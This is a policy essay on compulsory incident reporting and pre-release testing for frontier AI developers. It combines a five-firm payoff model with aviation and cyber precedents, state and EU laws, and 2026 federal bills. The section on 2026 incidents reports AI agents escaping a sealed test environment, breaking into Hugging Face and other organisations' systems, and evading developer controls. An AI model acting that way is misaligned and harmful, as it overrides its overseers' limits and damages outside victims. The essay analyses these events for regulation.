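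Exclusion turns the free-rider problem into an assurance problem. A firm that joins an exchange with one other member gets 2 − 3 = −1, so it gains from joining only if at least two others report. If it thinks each of the other four will report with probability *p*, it expects lessons worth 8*p* and should report if 8*p* > 3, or *p* is above 37.5 per cent. This threshold is much lower than in the weakest-link case, where a firm had to be about 84 per cent sure of each of the others.

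Excluding silent firms from shared incident reports is worse for the public than publishing the reports openly. If five firms each have one incident and all report, each firm can learn from the other four, which makes twenty chances to learn. If one firm stays silent under open publication, the other four miss its lesson, so four chances are lost. Under members-only sharing, the silent firm also misses the other four's lessons, so eight are lost, and its model may still contain faults that every competitor has fixed. If each missed lesson costs the public an expected $5 million, one firm's silence costs the public $20 million under open publication and $40 million under members-only sharing.

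### Three ways to share the lessons

Under a third design, every developer must report incidents confidentially to an authority, which removes the names and shares the lessons with all developers. Suppose confidentiality and some legal protection reduce a developer's loss per report from 3 to 1.

| | Open publication | Members-only exchange | Compulsory confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's result if all report | 5 | 5 | 7 |
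| Silent firm's result if the other four report | 8 | 0 | 8, less the expected penalty |
| Lessons missed if one firm is silent | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Who can read the lessons | Anyone, including criminals | Firms that report | Whoever the authority chooses |

Publishing incident reports lets researchers, customers and legislators judge a developer for themselves. But a full account of how someone got a model to help with a weapon would also show others how to do it. Kolt and colleagues list such information hazards among the main obstacles to any reporting scheme.

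AI companies already have a members-only exchange. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Thomas would put in charge of self-regulation, announced an agreement among its members to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. An exchange like this suits large developers that expect to deal with one another for years. It is less useful against an obscure developer with a dangerous model, because that developer has few dealings with the others and may not mind being left out. A newcomer may also have no incidents to share. Kolt and colleagues' scheme partly solves that problem by also counting test results and descriptions of safeguards as contributions.

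When reporting is compulsory, developers no longer face exclusion for failing to report, so a penalty has to replace it. If the authority would discover one hidden incident in ten, the fine has to be more than $30 million to outweigh a reporting cost of $3 million. Legal protection for developers that report reduces the fine needed. If it cuts the reporting cost to $1 million, a fine of a little over $10 million is enough.

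Kolt and colleagues suggest a voluntary substitute for the fine. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in instalments for as long as they took part in good faith. This would hold members to their promise if someone could tell when they broke it. It wouldn't affect a firm that never joined.

Developers can withhold incident reports from a firm that doesn't share its own, so the collective-action argument for a mandate is weaker for reporting than for testing. If only the firms' interests mattered, a club whose members shared reports with each other might be enough. The main reason to make reporting compulsory is the danger to other people, who are worse off when a club punishes a careless firm by withholding reports from it.

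### What pilots report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over the programme, which became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes identifying details before it circulates the lessons. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule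 and reports it within ten days generally escapes the penalty, even if the FAA learns of the breach some other way, provided the pilot has no other recent violation. NASA has received more than two million reports.

That total shows that a voluntary scheme can attract people who have something to lose, but not what share of incidents they report. The protection covers individuals who made an honest mistake, whereas an AI incident often results from a company's decision about how to build or test a model. The United States also makes reporting mandatory for the worst events, requiring aircraft operators to notify federal accident investigators immediately of crashes and certain serious incidents.

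The European Union makes reporting compulsory for a much wider range of events. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers must report listed occurrences within 72 hours, and their employers have another 72 hours to tell the authorities. Subject to national criminal law, governments may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach they learned of only through a report, and employers may not punish staff for what they reported. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Employers must also analyse what went wrong and report their findings, normally within three months.

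Denmark had tried this combination earlier, in a 2001 law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents and made failure to report an offence, but kept the reports confidential and shielded controllers from punishment for what they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Incidents themselves can't have increased sixtyfold, so nearly all of the increase must have been incidents that would previously have gone unreported. A low count of reported incidents can therefore badly mislead a regulator. Because the law introduced compulsion and protection together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the increase.

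### What hacked companies report

Cyberattacks are a closer comparison, since the victim deciding whether to report is usually a company with customers, shareholders and lawyers, and it usually decides not to. When the FBI got into the network of Hive, a gang that held companies' data to ransom, it could compare the gang's list of victims with the complaints it had received. In January 2023 the FBI's director said that only about 20 per cent of the victims had gone to law enforcement. Few other figures on reporting are as good, because outsiders can rarely count the incidents that companies concealed.

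Legal protection alone has not solved this problem. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected American companies that passed details of cyber threats to the government, which then shared them with everyone in its automated exchange. Participants could receive warnings without sending any, and most did. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large federal contributor withdrew over security concerns. The exchange depended on very few contributors, as the five-firm example would predict for open sharing.

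In 2022 Congress made reporting mandatory through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies in sectors such as energy and health to report major incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Nobody may use the report itself as evidence against the company in court, but the facts behind it are not protected. The requirement depends on detailed rules, which CISA proposed in 2024 and then postponed.

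### What AI developers must report

Three American states and the European Union require frontier developers to report incidents. All three state laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they set stricter rules for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The main texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act's reporting rules, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

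| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act (**not in force until 1 January 2027**) | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
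| Illinois SB 315 (**not in force until 1 January 2027**) | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
| EU AI Act (duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026; **August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025**) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
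| EU code of practice (voluntary, published July 2025) | Signatories | Serious incidents, with regular updates | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None of its own, but the Act's fines apply |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies the gap between California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines as one of the main differences between two otherwise similar laws.

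The most important limit on the state laws is their definition of a critical safety incident. In California and Illinois it covers four kinds of event:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
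3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the last item covers a near miss. If thieves copied a model's weights but hadn't yet hurt anybody, these definitions generally wouldn't require the developer to report it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Such a law would have covered TWA's crash but not United's near miss of 1974.

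A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to report, but the fines in the table apply only to large developers. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains this for California, and IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, explains it for New York. A small company with a dangerous model therefore again has the least reason to comply. Even for a large developer, the maximum fine for a first violation is lower than the $3 million that a report costs in the example, and the chance that nobody finds out lowers the expected fine further.

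Employees can raise that chance. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. In California, those employees can also sue. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for those who use it and quarterly summaries for the board. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. California dropped protection for contractors, who do some of the industry's testing, when it amended its bill.

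The state laws also provide much more for collecting lessons from incidents than for sharing them with other developers. In California, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and officials may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reporting section doesn't require officials to warn other developers. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual "anonymized and aggregated" summary of the incidents it has reviewed, according to the text on Counsel Stack. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by the start of 2029.

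In the five-firm example, if every firm reports but the government doesn't share the lessons, each gives up 3 and gets nothing back. If the annual summary conveys a quarter of what the full reports would have taught, each firm gets back 2, which leaves it 1 worse off than if nobody had reported. The public may still benefit, because officials who know about an incident can respond to it. Kolt and colleagues count this "regulatory visibility" as one of three aims of reporting, along with greater awareness of risks and better industry practice. The state laws serve this aim much better than the other two.

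Removing names from incident reports may not conceal much. NASA can keep a pilot who reports an incident anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. If a report described an unnamed frontier developer whose agents broke into another company's servers, there would be perhaps half a dozen suspects, and journalists would soon identify the right one. To keep the developer's identity secret, officials would have to leave out most of the details that others could learn from.

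### The incidents of 2026

Several frontier developers had incidents in 2026 that would have been worth knowing about early. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems that had begun a few days earlier. No one had yet publicly identified the attacker. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. It published a technical report in late August, alongside reviews by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

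OpenAI was therefore explaining an attack that its victim had already made public, when staying silent would have been risky. Its report and the outside reviews still contained far more than any of the state laws requires. Other developers could learn from them that agents may work together to find a way out of a supposedly sealed test environment, and that they should search their own records for signs of this.

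On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. The order of events suggests that one company's disclosure makes the next one easier, either because it prompts others to check their records or because an admission is less embarrassing when a rival has just made a similar one. If so, a firm's loss from reporting falls as more firms report instead of staying fixed at 3, and the assurance problem would be easier to solve. The dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

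The incidents do show how long it can take for developers to learn from each other's failures. About three months passed between the first of Anthropic's incidents and its disclosure, and the attack on Hugging Face happened in that time. It isn't clear when Anthropic noticed what its models had done, and a warning in the spring might not have led OpenAI to change its tests. But the sequence resembles that of United and TWA closely enough to show how sharing information faster could help.

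Incidents during evaluations at Meta and Google also came to light in 2026. In another case, the Australian government received late notice of an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The victim of an intrusion needs to know first, because it has to change passwords and perhaps warn patients. Yet the three state laws send a developer's report to state officials, not to the organisation whose systems its model entered. California and Illinois don't include foreign governments among those to whom officials may forward a report, though New York's wording, "other governmental entities", might be broad enough to include them. Data breach laws may require a warning, but none of the AI laws in the table would clearly have ensured that Australia received one.

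It is doubtful whether California's law, the only one of the three in force that summer, required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The only other category that might apply covers models that deceive their developers. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents used deception against the company, whether the test was designed to elicit such behaviour, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European code fits the facts better, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model. It is less certain that the code covers a model still in internal testing. Meta declined to sign the code when it was published, but the Act itself still binds the company.

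The best-known incident of the year may thus have fallen outside the most developed American reporting law. The public learned of it because the victim spoke up, the developer of the agents involved investigated, and outside researchers examined the evidence. A reporting duty is most useful for incidents that no victim is able to recognise, because those are less likely to become public this way.

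### Thin reports and protected reporters

Critics of compulsory reporting object that a company required to report incidents will disclose as little as it can. The state laws make this easy because they require the reporting forms to cover only a date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to.

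Suppose filing a thin report lowers a firm's payoff by 0.5 and raises each other firm's by 0.2. If the law penalizes firms only for failing to report, and not for reporting vaguely, every firm files a thin report and gains 0.3 overall, compared with 5 if all reported fully. A members-only exchange has the same weakness if any report, however empty, counts as a contribution.

Companies do withhold information about incidents, even when they have to report them. American car makers have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and Tesla has routinely had its descriptions of what happened redacted from the public data as confidential business information. Requiring reports can also produce too many of them. When the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to disclose material cyberattacks, some filed before they had decided whether an attack was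 material, and in May 2024 an official asked companies to file such reports under a different heading.

Worse, developers may avoid finding out about incidents. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The state deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred, so a company that monitors its agents carelessly will have less to report. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a separate duty to test and keep records.

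The usual solution is to protect those who report. Kolt and colleagues propose "safe harbours", rules that shield a company from liability arising from its participation. They also propose penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. They did part of this work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would benefit from such a shield, but Denmark's experience suggests they are right that this protection is important.

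By this standard the state laws are weak. They keep reports from the public, but their reporting sections don't stop officials from using a report against the company that filed it. In Illinois the report goes directly to the Attorney General, who can also seek the fines. From 2028 an honest report may reveal that a large developer broke its own published safety framework, which is punishable. Pilots saw the same problem with the FAA's programme, so the FAA had to hand it to NASA.

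Protection would go too far if reporting an incident cancelled all liability for it. A developer could then escape liability for a reckless release by filing a few pages of explanation, and the people harmed would go uncompensated. The rule for American infrastructure companies avoids this problem by keeping the report itself out of court but letting victims sue on evidence they obtain elsewhere.

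A legal shield also won't produce full reports unless companies must report fully to get it. In the example, protection cuts a company's loss from a full report from 3 to 1, but a thin report still loses it only 0.5. If the law protected only what a company had fully disclosed, the company would lose more by leaving something out. Follow-up questions from investigators also help. The European code requires signatories to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved an incident and to send a final report within 60 days after that. A company can easily write one vague statement, but staying vague is harder when officials ask about the previous statement each month.

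## Testing before release, exemptions and ways out

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. Under a release regime, a developer must test its model before releasing it, and may also have to wait for the results or for official permission. Waiting creates a competitive disadvantage that reporting doesn't, because rivals that don't wait can win customers while the developer holds back a finished model.

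### What waiting costs

In the five-firm example, testing costs each firm $10 million. Suppose that $6 million pays for the tests and the other $4 million is sales that a firm loses if it waits and its four rivals don't, with $1 million going to each rival. The earlier tables counted this loss but not the rivals' gain. If *k* firms test and wait, each of them gets the shared benefit of 4*k* (in millions of dollars), pays 6 for tests, and loses 1 to each of the 5 − *k* firms that don't wait, for a net of 5*k* − 11. Each of the other firms gets 4*k* in safety and *k* in captured sales, or 5*k* in total.

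| Firms that test and wait | Each of them gets | Each other firm gets | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | −1 | 10 | 28 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 42 |
| 4 | 9 | 20 | 56 |
| 5 | 14 | – | 70 |

If a rule requires all five firms to test, none of them loses sales to a rival that releases earlier. Testing then costs each firm 6 instead of 10, and each nets 14 instead of 10. The rule still needs a penalty of more than 6 for firms that skip testing.

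Each firm outside the rule reduces the payoff of every firm inside it by 5, of which 4 is lost safety and 1 is lost sales. The firms that test net 9 each with one outsider and 4 each with two, and they lose 1 each with three.

Time is especially valuable to AI developers. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports the view of Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, that developers recover the cost of training a model in the first few months of general release. One Senate bill would require developers to give the government access to a model 45 days before release. Suppose this delays the release by the full 45 days, and that a model earns most of its money in the six months before a rival overtakes it. A firm that waits alone loses about a quarter of that time. If its rivals' next models are also delayed by 45 days, the firm keeps its six months, but its money is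 tied up for longer and customers wait longer for a better product.

A universal testing rule can remove the competitive losses from delayed release only if every firm waits about equally long. If officials took 45 days over each model and could examine only one at a time, the last of five firms to apply would wait 225 days. Having too few testers would therefore bring those losses back. The federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had an annual budget of $15 million when the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) proposed raising it to $100 million.

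### Rules in force and a voluntary programme

| Rules | Who falls under them | Tests or audits | Who can stop a release | Can a developer decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, but nobody has to approve it first | Not if it offers the model in the EU |
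| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers must follow their own published safety framework | No approval needed; the state can seek fines | No |
| New York RAISE Act (**not in force until 1 January 2027**) | As in California | As in California | As in California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (**not in force until 1 January 2027**) | As in California | As in California, with a yearly outside audit of large developers from 2028 | As in California | No |
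| US voluntary programme (June 2026) | Frontier developers that agree to take part | Government tests, chiefly of what a model can do in cyberattacks | Officially nobody | On paper, yes |

Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, as Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes.

None of the state laws sets a test that a model must pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company held to its own framework can lower the standard by rewriting the framework, and most of the changes Zhu traced did lower it. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer kept its commitments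 but will not judge whether those commitments were adequate.

The American testing programme comes from an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Ball argues that this voluntary programme works as an involuntary approval system. Soon after the order, the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of users at the government's request. The right to refuse a test does little for a company if officials can keep its model off the market anyway. Ball adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model cleared.

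Two interventions in one month don't prove that every release needs permission, and each may have had its own reasons. Ball was also about to join OpenAI, one of the two companies affected. But people with quite different sympathies describe the programme similarly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) welcomes a bill that would require a licence for each advanced model, and says the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Ball's forecast that the approach would "break the AI industry within three to six months" was too gloomy, since developers were still pressing ahead with more advanced models in December.

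An unwritten approval system is a poor substitute for a mandate, even if it catches dangerous models. A developer can't prepare for criteria it hasn't seen or tell whether its rivals are waiting as long as it is. That matters because, in the example, equal waiting raises each firm's gain from 10 to 14. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, drew a similar lesson from Anthropic's suspension. It accepted that the government has to deal with the security risks of advanced models, but wanted a transparent and legally sound process.

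### The federal bills in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. That same week, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before November's elections. Democrats then won both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

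The main proposals differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, a developer could release its model unless the Commerce Secretary stepped in. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

1. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on its capabilities and risks when it released the model.
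2. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
3. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also retain a licensed verification organisation to assess its safeguards continuously.

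The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

The verification organisations would apply a weaker standard than Learned Hand's rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable safety as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, an untested model has a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing a $10 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $200 million a year. If the model is worth $1 billion a year to its users, it meets the standard without any tests. Hand's rule would still require the tests,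 because they cost $10 million and prevent $150 million of expected harm.

Anthropic's draft bill would also let a release go ahead by default but would make a model harder to stop. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

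Since Washington suspended Anthropic's models in June, the company has an obvious interest in making officials persuade a judge first. Requiring a judge's approval also protects companies from a government that wants to punish them for something else. But the word "imminent", which both bills use, may leave out much of the danger. A 2 per cent chance of catastrophe over a year probably isn't imminent, so officials might be unable to use either power on the fifth company's untested model until something had started to go wrong. They would therefore have to rely mainly on routine tests.

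Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar the sale of any advanced model until the government approved it. If officials were slow, developers and customers would have to wait, whereas under an emergency power the public would be exposed to any harm in the meantime. Research by Guerreiro and colleagues supports requiring approval where the harm would be rare and far greater than a company could pay for. Schiff (2026) also argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation must require independent monitors at all AI companies.

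Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the current bills. It is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, and is separate from Senator Mark Warner's proposal of the same name. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they were used internally or released, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that failed federal safety standards. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's capabilities grew. Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency powers would take effect sooner.

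In September, Senate negotiators discussed a broader "duty of care". Under it, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft also included a power to block releases and would have overridden state AI laws. The federal courts would have had a role too (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Such a duty avoids writing into law a test that could become outdated, but a developer may not learn what counts as reasonable until a dispute arises.

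Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act, which was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The original bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revised version, which she summarised on 19 November, would let stricter state laws survive, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. It would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* found no consensus in early December on what a final law should contain. President Trump continues to resist rules that might slow the industry.

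### Small firms and equivalent tests

A firm that escapes a testing rule still benefits when its rivals test, however it escapes. The ways of escaping differ in how much danger the firm adds and in what a government can do about it.

Size thresholds exempt firms with small models or small budgets. In the earlier example, one exempt firm whose model is as dangerous as the leading firms' adds about 1.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. With five leading firms and ten smaller ones, all with equally dangerous models, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 7 per cent a year if all fifteen tested and about 20 per cent if the ten were exempt. Few small firms have models this dangerous today, but size becomes a worse guide to danger as methods improve. SmarterX notes that more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capability with far less computing power. If the computation required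 halved every year, a capability that takes 4 × 10^26 operations now would take 10^26, the American threshold, in two years.

European officials can deal with this by designating a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below their threshold. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Its "large" tier requires both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion over three years and sold nothing would not have to be audited. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory because it requires only one of the two. However, the FRONTIER Act counts affiliated companies together, which stops a developer from splitting itself into exempt pieces, and its emergency orders could apply to a frontier developer of any size. A cheap automated screen of every capable model would close most of the remaining gap.

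A waiver for equivalent testing is much safer, since the firm still does its share of testing and adds little or no risk if the other tests really are equivalent. But it can be hard to tell whether they are. If Britain accepted American tests in place of its own, British officials would need to know what the Americans had looked for and found, which is hard while the American government keeps the details of its programme private. A waiver should therefore let a developer skip a repeat test only if it shows the results of the original one.

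The EU's code of practice lets a signatory skip independent outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already met the code's standards, or if the signatory has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could become common. Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, estimates that the United States has perhaps 500 top AI researchers, and he doubts that many would leave a developer to audit one. If evaluators are scarce, the remedy is to train and pay more of them, because a shortage doesn't make an untested model any safer.

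### Moving abroad, publishing the weights and staying inside

A developer that moves abroad still benefits from lower global risk, and moving doesn't make its model any less dangerous. A government can respond by regulating the models sold in its market, regardless of where their developers are based. The EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the European market, and the FRONTIER Act would cover foreign companies that do business in the United States.

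Some firms may leave a market instead of complying. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a technology lobbyist warned at a December panel that smaller services might withdraw from American states whose rules were too burdensome. Withdrawal protects residents from the mistakes a model makes with its own customers, but it does little to protect them from a cyberattack or an epidemic, which can start anywhere.

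A developer that publishes its model's weights can create a longer-lasting danger. Suppose a model carries a 2 per cent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and a dangerous fault is discovered three months after release. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, which limits the total risk to about 0.5 per cent. Copies of an open model stay in use, and at the same yearly rate the chance of a catastrophe over five years would be about 10 per cent. Defences may improve in that time, but users may also strip out the safeguards.

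An emergency order can't solve this, because it binds the developer but not the thousands of people who already have copies. Testing has to come before the developer releases the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing weights can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the model was already on sale in closed form. EU law relaxes some documentation duties for open models, but not for those with systemic risk.

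Internal use is the largest gap in rules that apply only once a model is released. A developer can run a powerful model for months without selling it, while benefiting from the safety its rivals pay for. The model can be as dangerous as it would be after release, or more so if the internal version has fewer safeguards and more access to computing power. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that used an unreleased model.

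Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, but the bill would probably not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It also covers a system only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that condition excludes newly launched models and open models that their developers give away.

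California makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their models internally. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model internally, and the SAFE AI Act would require tests before that use began. The more strictly a law delays release, the more these rules on internal use matter, because a company with a finished model it can't yet sell has a strong reason to use it for its own research.

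### Market access as the price of staying out

The four firms that test can't stop the fifth from benefiting, but governments can withhold other things it wants, most importantly permission to sell. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is a framework and not yet a bill, takes this furthest. Every AI company would need a federal charter, and Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. The framework doesn't define an "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The charter would also regulate boards, unions and company structure. A testing rule needs only a narrow version, in which a developer can't offer a covered model until it shows it has done the tests.

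Withholding market access gets a firm to test if the firm would lose more than the $6 million it saves by not testing. Suppose a foreign developer earns $5 million a year in the United States and $5 million in the EU. If only one of them requires tests, the developer gives up that market and is $1 million better off. If both do, refusing would lose it $10 million, so it tests. The two governments can therefore get the developer to test by acting together, even if neither could alone. Once the developer has tested and repaired its model, people in every other country are safer too, provided it doesn't keep selling the unrepaired version elsewhere.

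Government contracts give the government less leverage, since they matter only to firms that have or want them. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and the company was still a leading developer at the end of the year. That dispute wasn't about skipped tests, and a government that can cut off a developer for failing a test can also do so for political reasons, unless the law defines the test and lets the company appeal. Legal protection for firms that test is a third possibility, but it matters least to firms with too few assets to be worth suing.

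When a firm is based abroad, all three depend on it wanting something from the government that imposes the rule. A developer financed by its own state may not care about foreign customers. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose, and blocking its website would hardly stop determined users from finding a copy.

Restrictions on computing power can affect some of these firms, because they need advanced chips even if they sell nothing abroad. The United States already restricts exports of such chips to China, though for security reasons rather than to enforce testing. Lau and colleagues describe how Chinese developers got round the restrictions by renting computing power in overseas data centres, until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on the practice in November. Governments have to update chip rules, like testing rules, as firms find ways around them, and the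 restrictions may encourage the target country to make its own chips.

If none of these measures can reach a developer, the remaining options are negotiation between governments and better defences at home. That such a developer exists is a weak excuse for exempting other developers from testing where the danger is an accident, because their models would still add to the risk, but it is a better excuse where the danger is misuse.

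### Deciding who should be exempt

A firm that asks for an exemption should have to satisfy a regulator on four points:

1. A screen shows that its model can't do the kind of harm the tests look for, or someone independent has already tested the model for that harm.
2. The regulator can see the results.
3. The firm can withdraw the model if the exemption turns out to be a mistake.
4. The reason for the exemption wouldn't excuse most other firms that have done no testing.

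The last condition prevents an exemption from becoming a general right to opt out. Expense is not on the list, because a subsidy can cover it.

Suppose a developer with 30 employees and $20 million in revenue has adapted another company's open model to plan biology experiments and wants to publish the new weights. A revenue threshold would exempt the firm, even though a quick screen finds that the model is far better at laboratory planning than the original, nobody has tested the new version, and the firm couldn't recall it after publication. The firm should have to test the model before release, but with a subsidy and a fixed deadline for the results, so that neither the cost of the tests nor a long queue puts it out of business.

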